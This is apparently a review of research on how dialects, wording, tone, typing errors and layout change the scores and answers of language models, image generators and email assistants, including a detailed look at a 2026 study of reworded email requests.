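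Differences of a point or two in this table mean little, because each task has only 100 questions. The quality of the rewrites is a bigger concern. Reviewers judged that 72.1% of them fully preserved the meaning, 21.4% partly preserved it and 6.5% did not. Unless the team fixed the faulty rewrites afterwards, changes in meaning could explain much of the average drop.

The Vietnamese results also show that a model can score almost as well in dialect as in the standard language and still perform poorly. GPT-4o averaged 77.8% in standard Vietnamese and lost about 1 point in dialect. Vistral-7B, a model adapted to Vietnamese, lost 1.5 points but scored only 51.3% in standard Vietnamese. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, scored exactly 33% on logical inference in standard Vietnamese and in all six dialects, about what a model would score by guessing among the three usual labels.

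Sami, Sumit and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Bengali Dialectal Bias*, found a similar regional pattern. They prepared 400 questions in standard Bengali and nine dialects, had native speakers correct all the machine translations, and collected answers from 19 open models from 2025 or earlier. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each model's answer to the dialect question against its answer to the standard one on a scale from 0 to 10, and people rechecked the uncertain cases. The average score was 7.68 for the Tangail dialect, which is close to standard Bengali, and 5.44 for the very different Chittagong dialect.

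Questions that asked for a definition were the hardest, averaging 5.68, compared with 7.60 for questions that asked for a name or number. A definition question is short and depends on recognising one term, so it gives the model little context. Larger models were not reliably better. On the Chittagong questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 8.32, while the much larger gpt-oss-120b scored 5.12.

These scores measure how consistent the quality of a model's answers is across the two versions, not whether those answers are correct. As Sami and colleagues acknowledge, a model that gives equally wrong answers to both versions shows no loss. A Bengali speaker therefore cannot use their ranking to decide which model to use.

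Dialect also affects models that process images or speech. *Many Dialects, Many Languages, One Cultural Lens* (2026) tested vision-language models with questions about the same picture in standard Bengali and five dialects, and found that the models were not fully robust to the change. *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models* (Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) found that speech models tended to be more robust to dialect when they were built on more robust text models.

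### Dialect words in image prompts

One unfamiliar word in a prompt can spoil the generated image. In *DialectGen*, Zhou, An and colleagues (2025) tested 17 image and video generators on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "eggplant" and the Indian English "brinjal". They took the words from dictionaries of African American, British, Chicano, Indian and Singapore English. Two speakers of the dialect had to agree that each pair meant the same thing and that the dialect prompt had no other reasonable reading. The final set has about 4,200 prompts.

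The team used software to score every picture against the standard wording, and people also rated a 5% sample. Each loss is relative to the score with the standard word.

With prompts of up to six words, losses in the human ratings ranged from 20% for DALL-E 3 with automatic prompt rewriting to 48% for the video model Wan 2.1. OpenAI's gpt-image-1 lost 22% on these prompts but only 9% on longer ones, because the other words gave more clues to the meaning. By the software's scores, gpt-image-1 lost 5% on short prompts with British words and about 26% on those with African American, Chicano or Indian words.

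Some failures come from dialect words that have another meaning in standard English. In African American English, "whip" means a car, but DALL-E Mini did not draw one when the prompt was "A man driving his whip". All these losses are larger than a typical dialect speaker would experience, because every prompt centers on a dialect word and many real requests contain none. The generators date from 2025 or earlier.

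The team's remedy changes the text encoder, the part of an image generator that turns the prompt into numbers. They trained it to give a dialect prompt nearly the same numbers that the original encoder gives the standard prompt:

training loss = average of 1 − cos(new encoder(dialect prompt), old encoder(standard prompt))

The training loss is zero when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, because their cosine is then 1. Training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with this loss raised its average score on dialect prompts from 57.8 to 78.0, but lowered its score for the same words in their standard meanings from 72.8 to 46.3. For example, a prompt for a rider with a whip might now produce an image of a car, because "whip" can mean "car" in dialect.

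Two additions to the encoder training largely solved this problem. One penalises changes to the encoding of prompts that use these words in their standard sense, and the other penalises changes in how ordinary captions relate to a set of reference images. With both, the dialect score was 77.7 and the score for standard meanings was 71.2, while the score for ordinary captions fell by less than a point. Having GPT-5 translate the prompts into standard English first raised the dialect score only to 64.6, but it doesn't require the prepared list of word pairs that the encoder training needs.

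### Why dialect lowers scores

The most common explanation is that models have seen too little text in the dialect, and the evidence for this is consistent but indirect. British English, which is well represented in training data, caused the smallest losses in almost every generator that *DialectGen* tested. In the Vietnamese test, the less probable a region's rewrites were under a small reference model, the larger the drop, except that two regions with nearly equal values were in reverse order. But dialects that are rare in training data are often also the furthest from the standard, so these comparisons can't separate the effect of limited exposure from that of linguistic distance.

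To measure how dialect text would affect training, Yang compared gradients, the adjustments a model would make to learn from each text. The gradients for the standard and dialect versions of the same question had an average similarity of 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for unrelated texts in standard English. Deleting 15% of the characters from a standard text had about the same effect as changing the dialect. This suggests that what a model learns in one dialect may carry over poorly to another. However, Yang did not train any models, so the experiment does not show that more dialect text would close the gap. Other experiments have tested this directly by training models further on dialect text.

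A second explanation is tokenisation. A tokeniser built on standard text can break a single dialect word into five or six fragments that carry little meaning (Platzgummer, McCrae and Ahmadi, 2026, *Versteasch du mi?*). The extra tokens take up more of the limited space a model can process at once, and the user may pay more, since providers often charge by the token. For English, the difference in token count is small. Yang found that African American English needed about 7 more tokens per 100 words than the standard version, while Indian and Singapore English generated by rules needed fewer.

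Yang also tested this explanation directly by making nine models process every question character by character, so that both dialects were split in the same way. The accuracy gap grew in five models and shrank in four, with no significant change overall, so how words are split at the time of use is unlikely to be the main cause. However, the models had still learned from text split in the usual way. To rule out an effect of that training, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different tokenizers, as Altıntaş and colleagues did for other kinds of variation.

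The third explanation is that later training passes on raters' dislike of a dialect. Developers often use a reward model, which learns from people's preferences to score replies and could learn that dislike too. Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answers to questions in both dialects. Eight gave significantly different scores for the two dialects, but which dialect scored higher depended on the task. On average, scores were higher for standard English in programming and for African American English in logic and planning, and all the effects were small. This is weak support for a general penalty on dialect, although reward models this inconsistent are also unlikely to correct an existing gap.

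### When models judge the writer

A model can interpret a message correctly and still rate its writer lower because of the dialect. If an employer uses a model to screen applications, this prejudice can lead to unfair rejections. An accuracy test would miss it because it only checks whether the model's answers are correct. To detect the prejudice, testers give a model texts that differ in dialect but not in content and compare its judgements of the writers.

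Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that language models were prejudiced against speakers of African American English, and that this affected decisions about the speakers' character, employability and criminality. Yang notes that such prejudice can appear in a model's reactions to dialect even when the model expresses none openly. Asking a model for its opinion of African Americans is therefore a poor test of this prejudice.

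*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reported a similar bias against speakers of regional German dialects, both in the adjectives models associated with them and in the models' decisions about them. The models were more biased when told that someone spoke a dialect than when shown text written in dialect.

The way a tester asks the question also affects how much bias a model shows. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of paired tweets, either one at a time or together, and found more bias when the model saw both tweets. A recruiter who asks a model to rank two applicants could therefore get a more biased result than one who asks for separate scores. The models tested included Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini, all released before 2026.

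*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six models, including Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1, label the sentiment of posts in African American English. To control for translation errors, the experiment translated each post into standard English and back, and kept only the posts whose original and back-translated versions got the same label. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these posts got a different label in standard English. The difference could come from misunderstanding the dialect or from a prejudice that links the dialect itself to a certain mood, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which.

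## Wording, tone and other matters of writing style

Speakers of one dialect can still ask the same question in different ways. The table shows an invented question varied by seven factors of writing style. The right answer to every version is 10:55.

| Factor | Example |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | A train leaves at 9:40 and takes 75 minutes. When does it arrive? |
| Paraphrase | If a 75-minute train journey starts at 9:40, what time does it end? |
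| Formality | Determine the time of arrival of a train that departs at 9:40 and whose journey lasts 75 minutes. |
| Politeness | Could you please tell me when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 75 minutes? Thank you! |
| Length | I'm picking up my aunt today and don't want to keep her waiting. Her train leaves at 9:40 and takes 75 minutes. When does it arrive? |
| Emotion | I'm so stressed about this!! A train leaves at 9:40 and takes 75 minutes. When does it arrive? |
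| Typing errors | A trian leaves at 9:40 and taeks 75 minutes. When does it arive? |
| Layout | QUESTION: A train leaves at 9:40 and takes 75 minutes. When does it arrive? ANSWER: |

The factors overlap, since the polite version is also longer than the baseline and the formal version is also a paraphrase. A tester who finds that performance drops on polite requests therefore needs to test a neutral version of the same length before attributing the drop to politeness.

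Layout mostly concerns developers and researchers. Few people type "QUESTION:" to a chatbot, but developers often put users' messages into templates with labels like this, and researchers do the same with benchmark questions.

The best-known result in this area comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues. As *Same Question, Different Answers* recounts, they showed in 2023 that trivial formatting changes, such as different capitalization, spacing or separators between parts of the prompt, could move a model's accuracy by up to 76 points. That was the largest difference they found, not a typical one, and the models are now several generations old. But the result made researchers doubt any score that came from a single layout. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report that changing the answer labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on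 ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

### One question in many wordings

*Same Question, Different Answers* changed the questions themselves. It tested 13 models, from the small Qwen-3 0.6B to GPT-4.1, on two benchmarks of factual knowledge (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two of mathematics (GSM8K and MATH-500).

GPT-4.1 mini wrote each paraphrase from a hint that gave either a structural change, such as reordering the clauses, or a tone, such as formal, casual or polite. A program discarded paraphrases that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether both versions asked for the same thing, and a separate classifier checked that each entailed the other. Annotators compared about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark. The tested models answered without random sampling, so that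 differences between answers would come from the wording.

Average accuracy usually changed by 0 to 5 points, and never by more than 7.3, but individual answers changed much more. On one benchmark, the result for the original wording differed from the most common result over all wordings for 23% of the questions. A model's results conflicted within up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases. Both maxima come from Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model. On the factual benchmarks a model could also decline to answer, so some conflicts there are between a wrong answer and no answer.

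GPT-4.1 was steadier, partly because its gains and losses on GSM8K mostly cancelled out. Of 970 questions, it got about 17 right in the original wording but wrong in most wordings, and about 13 wrong in the original but right in most wordings. Its result changed on about 30 questions, but the net loss was only 4, or 0.4 points.

The next table gives GPT-4.1's accuracy in percent. Strict accuracy is the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording. The last column shows how often the annotators agreed with the automatic check of the paraphrases.

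| Benchmark | Original wording | Average over wordings | Strict accuracy | Annotators' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 96.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 98.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 70.0 | 92.4 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 84.6 | 94.6 |

The largest gap between original and strict accuracy, 24 points on GSM8K, is the least trustworthy. The annotators disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs, and each question had about eight paraphrases. If every disagreement meant a faulty paraphrase, and the faults were spread at random, nearly half of the questions would have at least one. A single faulty paraphrase can spoil a question's strict score, though not every fault changes the answer.

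The results of Qwen-3 32B support the same conclusion. With reasoning on, its strict accuracy was 93.6% on the competition problems of MATH-500 but only 71.1% on the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. Part of the GSM8K loss is probably due to the test itself.

The researchers repeated the GSM8K comparison using only paraphrases that GPT-5 also approved. The annotators' agreement rose to about 97.7%. The share of questions on which GPT-4.1's original and most common results differed fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, and GPT-4.1 mini's share halved. The gap between the best and worst wordings remained substantial, so bad paraphrases explain only some of the instability. TruthfulQA is better evidence because the annotators agreed with 98% of the verdicts. GPT-4.1 still lost almost 18 points between original and strict accuracy on that benchmark.

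Reasoning made models more consistent. Qwen-3 8B kept about 67% of its correct TruthfulQA answers in every wording without reasoning, and about 84% with it. The comparison is rough because the scored questions were not the same, with 382 scored without reasoning and 262 with it.

Since models often answer at least one wording of a question correctly, the study also tested a remedy called self-paraphrasing. The model writes several paraphrases of the question, then uses them as context for a single answer. On part of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models. GPT-4.1's share rose from 39.4% to 41.8%, with almost no additional wrong answers.

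Self-paraphrasing made several weaker models give many more wrong answers. Qwen-3 8B's correct answers rose by 1.3 points, but its wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3% because it declined far fewer questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct answers rose by 3.1 points, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Evaluations of the method should therefore count wrong answers as well as correct ones. The test didn't establish whether self-paraphrasing makes answers more consistent across wordings.

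### Whether rankings survive

Many people use benchmarks only to choose between models, so a drop in scores that affects all models equally would matter little to them. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether rewording questions affects models equally, using 34 models and about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options stayed the same. To imitate users with different habits, the team drew 1,000 random mixtures of original and reworded questions and scored the models on each.

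They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and a tau of 0 means there is no relationship between them. Tau was above 0.9 on every benchmark. If there are no ties, at least 95% of the 561 pairs of models kept their order.

The scores were less stable. On the exam benchmark MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher with the original wording than they typically did with mixed wordings, five scored about the same and one scored lower. On average, the models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions across the six wordings.

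Models may do better on the original wording because they saw it in training. Lunardi and colleagues found a slight tendency for older benchmarks, which are more likely to be in the training data, to show more of these drops, but it was not statistically significant. Memorisation also can't explain all the changes, because rewording memorised questions would mainly turn right answers wrong, whereas GPT-4.1's answers on GSM8K changed in both directions almost equally often.

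The rankings were stable largely because the chosen models differed so much in average accuracy, which ranged from 24% to 87%. Rewording would have to lower a model's accuracy enormously to reverse the order of two models that far apart. Rankings of models with similar accuracy change more easily. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models from the Llama and Qwen families and found that a single alteration changed the ranking in 63% of cases. Putting quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt disrupted the ranking most, while splitting words and putting spaces around punctuation disrupted it much less. A single wording is therefore enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to choose between two that are a point or two apart.

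### When the grader is at fault

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording arises because scoring programs mark correct answers wrong. If the answer key contains "Danube", a program that requires an exact match will reject the reply "It's the Danube River". If one wording of the instructions tends to produce the short reply and another the long one, the score will depend on the wording, even though the model's answer is correct both times.

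One study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 instruction templates and graded the answers in two ways. The first used the usual automatic rules, which for multiple-choice questions count the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, regardless of what it would write. In the second, Gemini 2.0 Flash read each reply and judged whether it matched the correct answer. Under the automatic rules, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When Gemini graded the replies, the standard deviation was half a point. The change in grading also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates from about 0.30 to 0.92.

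Automatic grading rules can work if they are flexible enough. The grading program for the MATH benchmark recognises different ways of writing the same expression, and the rankings were as stable with it as with the judge. The problem is rigid matching, so if scores differ by dozens of points between two layouts, a tester should first look at the raw replies.

However, the experiment varied only the instructions around each question, so it is weak evidence about what happens when users reword the question itself. In the team's own human check, annotators graded 600 answers for each benchmark, from 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions and changed for 27%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, it changed for 48%. Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that templates hardly matter. Templates do hardly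 affect the average score, but a user who chooses the wrong template for one of the other questions still gets a wrong answer.

Studies that carefully grade free-form answers also find stable averages and unstable individual answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, a panel of four models graded the factual answers, and a label counted only if at least three agreed. For mathematics, a program treated 0.25 and 1/4 as the same number. Average accuracy changed little, which is consistent with the grading objection, but many individual answers changed. The disagreement between the two studies is less about the data than about whether "sensitivity" should mean changes in the average or in individual answers.

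The objection applies more directly to Lunardi and colleagues, who counted the model's most probable next token as its answer. Six of their models had almost identical scores near 25%, presumably because the scoring registered the same option every time. These models look perfectly consistent but are useless. However, the answer format was the same for every paraphrase, so rigid scoring alone would have penalised all wordings about equally and is unlikely to account for most of the changed answers.

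Rewording can also lower scores when a model gives no written answer that could be misread, as with embedding models, which produce only lists of numbers. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) found that paraphrasing lowered embedding models' scores on similarity tasks by 3.9 points on average.

### Rewording the answer options

The wording of multiple-choice options also affects the result when a program compares the probabilities a model assigns to the text of each option. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, isolated this effect with two English models of a billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary English text, and the other on the same documents after a model had translated them into Spanish and back, which changed the wording but kept the facts. By the standard score, the first model was 2.3 points ahead on ARC-Easy, another set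 of science questions, and 4.4 points ahead on HellaSwag, in which a model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a text.

Their method, ParaEval, adds up to five paraphrases of every option, right and wrong, and gives each option the score of its most probable wording:

option score = highest value of log P(wording | question) over all wordings of the option

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. This method shrank the gap to 0.1 points on ARC-Easy and put the second model 1.3 points ahead on HellaSwag. It also worked for pairs of English and Spanish models trained on the same content. At eight billion parameters, the English model's lead on MMLU fell from 3.4 points to 0.4. Models tended to assign higher probability to plain terms than to descriptions. For example, they assigned higher probability to "Streak test" than to "Drag an edge of the mineral across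 a tile".

The wrong options also need their best wording, because choosing the best wording for the correct option alone can only raise that option's probability. Doing this raised accuracy by at least five points. When every option had its best wording, some scores fell. The ordinary English model's accuracy on HellaSwag fell from 44.5% to 41.5%, which suggests that awkwardly worded wrong options had been easy to reject.

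ParaEval supports the grading objection, because it shows that two models with the same knowledge can score differently when the answer text is fixed. It can't show that models are robust to rewording, because the question stays the same and a model that recognises only one of six wordings of the answer gets full credit. Janeiro and colleagues chose this rule to measure knowledge, and they note that averaging over the wordings would measure robustness instead.

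### Medical advice

A change in a model's medical advice may harm a patient. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. They tested GPT-4, two Llama-3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, all from 2024 or earlier. The messages came from 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4 and 147 health questions from Reddit. The team left out conditions that affect only one sex because some of the alterations swapped or removed the patient's gender.

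Llama-3-8B rewrote the messages to sound uncertain or "colorful", meaning dramatic and exaggerated. A program added typos, extra spaces and exclamation marks, or changed the text to all lower-case or all capital letters. The researchers recorded whether each reply advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician or get a resource such as a test.

Advice on managing the problem at home changed the most. The table gives the differences from the baseline in percentage points, averaged over the models and both sets of messages.

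| Change to the message | Advice changed | Less care advised | Less care advised, wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the 1.0 for typing errors. The last column matters most for safety. Per thousand messages, typing errors added about 18 cases in which a model wrongly advised less care, and colourful language added about 59. When the messages contained extra spaces, Gourabathina and colleagues found about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

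The results for typing errors, spaces and exclamation marks are the easiest to interpret, because a program made only those changes. The colourful messages were also 10% to 15% longer than the originals, and there was no control rewrite to separate the effect of tone from the other effects of rewriting. Tone may also carry information, since a doctor might reasonably respond differently to a patient who sounds unsure about a symptom. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing how models and clinicians change their treatment decisions when the patient's gender or the style or format of the text changes.

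Formal language can also cause errors. Live Science reports a test in which models accepted about 9% of false medical claims written in casual, Reddit-style language, but 46% of those written in formal clinical language. One formal text was a hospital discharge note that recommended cold milk for bleeding in the oesophagus. Such a note also differs from a Reddit post in its apparent source, so formality may not be the only cause. Still, a hospital that tests its assistant only with casual messages would miss this failure.

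### Whether newer models are less sensitive

How much a change to a prompt hurts performance depends on the type of change. Romanou and colleagues tested four types on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both from 2025, and on older open models. Word-level changes include typing errors, missing small words and extra spaces. Padding puts characters such as quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. Added context includes emotional phrases and descriptions of a persona. The fourth type is paraphrase. For each type, the table shows the drop in points under the most harmful alteration, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

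| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding has become much less of a problem. It lowered the small Llama model's score by more than 20 points and the two commercial models' scores by less than 2. Word-level changes still cause losses similar to those seen in older models. GPT-5 also lost more from paraphrases than any of the open models, but it ran with minimal reasoning, so these figures may overstate the loss for people who use it with more reasoning.

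These are worst cases, and they are somewhat exaggerated because each is the largest of several drops measured in single runs. Ordinary typos lower scores less than the first column might suggest. Typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's MMLU score by about 2 points.

Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy but made it only slightly more robust. Under three of the most harmful word-level changes, accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 with it. Reasoning helped much more against paraphrases in *Same Question, Different Answers*, perhaps because a fluent paraphrase still gives the model clean text to reason about.

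Real messages can contain several faults at once. Romanou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B with pairs of alterations, and some pairs lowered its MMLU score by up to about 45%, far more than any single alteration did. The order of the two alterations also affected the result. They did not repeat this test on the commercial models.

They also estimated that rewording the same question accounted for roughly half of the variation between right and wrong answers for most of the open models, and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Messing's much smaller figure for prompt wording on MMLU is not directly comparable, because it measures the uncertainty of the average score, in which opposite changes cancel out. The larger figure counts every question whose result changes, along with any randomness in the model's answers.

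Multiple-choice questions leave a model little room to misunderstand what the user wants. Agents have more ways to go wrong, and wording still matters for newer models on agent tasks. Changes in wording lowered the scores of GPT-5.5 on GAIA and gpt-5.6-terra on ToolTalk.

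## A full test: email assistants given reworded requests

The ToolTalk result for gpt-5.6-terra comes from *Lost in the Request*, an October 2026 study of email assistants by Chen and colleagues. The team varied one factor at a time, included control rewrites, checked every variant and used paired significance tests. They then looked for the stage at which each system went wrong, which few robustness studies do.

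### The three benchmarks

*EnronQA* (Ryan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an assistant can answer questions about a user's email. The emails come from 150 inboxes at the energy company Enron, and a US regulator made them public in 2003. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote the questions and answered them. Its answer became the official one if a second model gave the same answer after reading the same email. Chen and colleagues used 400 of these questions. For each one, a search program called a *retriever* picks five emails from the user's inbox, and the tested model answers from those five. This method is called *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG. GPT-5.4 then marks the answer right or wrong.

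The other two benchmarks test agents that carry out requests with software tools. The team took 50 difficult conversations, with 194 user messages and 28 tools, from ToolTalk. A conversation succeeds only if the agent makes every required call and takes no incorrect action. The test restores the correct history before each message, so one mistake cannot cause the next. Scores are still low. GPT-4 succeeded in 50.0% of the difficult conversations in Farn and Shin's *ToolTalk* (2023), only slightly below gpt-5.6-terra's baseline, though the two set-ups may differ.

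*WorkBench* (Styles, Miller and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office with an inbox, a calendar and three other databases. A typical email task is to forward the latest message on some subject to a colleague. A program compares the final databases with the correct result, so the agent can use any steps that produce it. Chen and colleagues used the 90 tasks that need only the email tools. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) corrects faulty prompts and answers in the benchmark, including ten tasks that an agent failed if it copied the text of an email exactly as shown. Chen and colleagues do not state which version they used. Such faults affect the baseline score more than the drops caused by rewording, because they usually spoil both the original task and the reworded one.

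OpenAI released the main model, gpt-5.6-terra, on 9 July 2026 alongside Sol, a more powerful model in the same family (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here*). The team also ran gpt-5.4-mini and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi-K2.6, but only on EnronQA and ToolTalk.

### Making and checking the variants

Chen and colleagues vary style along five axes. Four axes have a control rewrite in plain language, but formality has none because neither a formal nor a casual message is neutral. The examples below are invented variants of "Forward the latest email about the staff roster to Fatima."

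| Axis | Control rewrite | Tested style | Example of the tested style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | Direct | Indirect | Fatima still doesn't have the latest email about the staff roster. |
| Formality | None | Formal | Would you be able to forward the latest email about the staff roster to Fatima? |
| Formality | None | Casual | hey can u fwd fatima the latest email about the staff roster thx |
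| Verbosity | Concise | Verbose | Just out of a meeting that ran way over and my coffee's cold, anyway, could you forward the latest email about the staff roster to Fatima, and then I really need lunch. |
| Emotion | Calm | Charged | I've got two minutes left, just get the latest staff roster email to Fatima! |
| Grammar | Grammatical | Non-grammatical | The latest email about staff roster, to Fatima you forward it? |

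The smaller OpenAI model, gpt-5.4-mini, wrote all the style variants. For each tested style, it wrote six candidates that took different approaches. For example, an indirect request could be a wish, a reason, or a remark that someone else had asked. From the acceptable candidates, a program kept the one whose opening words were least common among those it had already kept. Otherwise, the test might have measured the effect of one stock phrase.

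To test dialect, the team used Multi-VALUE's grammar rules to rewrite the requests in Indian, Colloquial Singapore, Black South African and Nigerian English. They set the density of dialect features to the maximum and call this a deliberate worst case. Most people would use fewer dialect features in a message to an assistant, but speakers' own rewrites might lower scores even more, as they did in ReDial.

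Every variant had to keep all numbers and protected details, such as usernames and addresses. GPT-5.4 checked each variant's intent and style. For the indirect, formal, casual and charged variants, it also checked whether a person might really have typed them. About 99% of the style variants passed on EnronQA, 93% on ToolTalk and 95% on WorkBench.

Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 120 variants, 20 in each tested style. They agreed on whether the request was the same for every variant, on the style for 82.5% of them, and on whether the variant seemed human for 80%. The sample had no dialect variants, so only the automatic checks provide evidence that those kept their meaning.

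### How much each condition cost

The table gives the drops for gpt-5.6-terra in points. Negative numbers are gains, and an asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05. The EnronQA results use SPLADE, the retriever that found the right email most often.

| Condition | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Baseline score* | *92.8* | *52.7* | *90.7* |
| Direct (control) | −0.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
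| Indirect | 3.2* | 22.4* | 10.7* |
| Formal | 1.0 | 13.9* | 12.2* |
| Casual | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Concise (control) | 0.0 | 9.0* | −4.1 |
| Verbose | 3.0* | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| Calm (control) | 0.5 | −1.3 | 1.9 |
| Charged | −0.5 | 8.7 | 8.5* |
| Grammatical (control) | 0.0 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Non-grammatical | 1.8 | 9.3* | 4.1 |
| Indian English | 3.9* | 14.7* | 1.9 |
| Singapore English | 2.6* | 8.7* | 7.0* |
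| Black South African English | 2.7* | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Nigerian English | 2.7* | 6.8 | 0.4 |

Indirect wording is the only style that significantly lowered all three scores. Formal wording lowered both agents' scores but not the question-answering score, and casual wording lowered no score by much. The four English varieties lowered scores by similar amounts on EnronQA, but on ToolTalk the drops ranged from nothing for Black South African English to 14.7 points for Indian English. Each benchmark measures success differently, so the sizes of the drops are comparable only within a column.

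Of the 42 comparisons in the table, 16 are significant, whereas chance alone would produce about two. The p-values are not corrected for multiple comparisons, so some of the 16 may be false positives. Under Holm's method, only the ToolTalk losses from indirect and formal wording remain significant. Under the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg method, between seven and ten losses remain significant, depending on how the published p-values were rounded. These include the losses from indirect wording on all three benchmarks, formal wording on both agent benchmarks, and Indian English on EnronQA and ToolTalk. No result for the other three varieties is significant under either method.

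The controls show that rewriting alone explains little of the largest losses. On ToolTalk, direct rewrites lowered scores by 2.0 points, while indirect ones lowered them by 22.4. The concise control was an exception. It lowered ToolTalk scores by 9.0 points, perhaps because shortening an already terse instruction removes something useful. Charged, non-grammatical and Singapore English requests also lowered ToolTalk scores by about 9 points, but these losses are hard to interpret because a supposedly neutral rewrite had as large an effect.

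WorkBench has been public since 2024, and Styles and Miller warn that newer models may have seen its tasks in training. The four controls also help to check for this. If gpt-5.6-terra had memorised the original wording, any rewrite should have lowered its WorkBench score, but none of the controls did so significantly.

Only 64 of the 90 indirect variants on WorkBench passed the checks, mostly because requests that only hinted at the action often no longer made clear which email they were about. Yet the detailed results list 90 tasks for this condition. If the other 26 ran with rejected variants, some of the 10.7-point drop reflects requests whose meaning had changed. If they ran with the original wording, the drop on the 64 valid variants would be about 15 points.

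### Whether the assistant found the right email

A wrong answer on EnronQA can occur because the retriever missed the right email or because the model received it and still answered wrongly. Chen and colleagues separate these causes with *recall at 5*, the share of questions for which the right email is among the five retrieved.

The test compared three retrievers. BM25 ranks emails by the words they share with the request. SPLADE also works with words, but uses a trained model to weight each one. BGE-M3 is an embedding model, so it compares the request and each email by meaning. The table gives each retriever's recall with the original wording and the drops in gpt-5.6-terra's answer accuracy when requests were reworded.

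| Retriever | Recall at 5, original wording | Accuracy drop, verbose | Accuracy drop, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 92.8 | 26.0 | 2.3 |
| BGE-M3 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| SPLADE | 93.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

Padding is mostly a problem for BM25. Its recall fell by 28 points on verbose requests, because remarks about meetings and coffee match other emails in the inbox. Of the questions whose email BM25 had found with the original wording, it still found the email for 95.7% in the least padded quarter of requests and 44.6% in the most padded quarter. SPLADE's recall hardly changed. A company with a keyword retriever could therefore remove most of this loss by replacing the retriever, without changing the language model.

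Indirect wording caused a similar loss with every retriever, which suggests that much of the loss comes from the answering step. The evidence is weaker than the team implies, though. With SPLADE, indirect requests lowered accuracy by 3.2 points and recall by 1.8. If every newly missed email turned a right answer into a wrong one, retrieval would account for slightly more than half of the loss. The evidence is stronger for dialect, where accuracy fell by 3.0 points on average and recall by only 0.9. The team did not test a remedy for either indirect wording or dialect.

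The tested model sometimes answered wrongly even when it had received the right email. Claude Opus 5 classified 118 such errors, on both original and restyled questions, and one of the researchers reviewed every label and changed 23. In 44 of the 118 cases, the model had answered the original wording correctly. Nineteen of these 44 answers contained unsupported claims, six were incomplete, four came from one of the other retrieved emails, and four were the wrong kind of answer, such as a name where the user wanted a time. In two, the model wrongly reported that the answer was missing. The other nine, about a fifth, were marked wrong only because the official answer was defective or GPT-5.4 graded too strictly.

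In another 237 cases, the search failed to give the model the right email. The model reported that the information was missing in only 23% of these cases. In 74%, it answered confidently, so a user would have had no warning of the failure.

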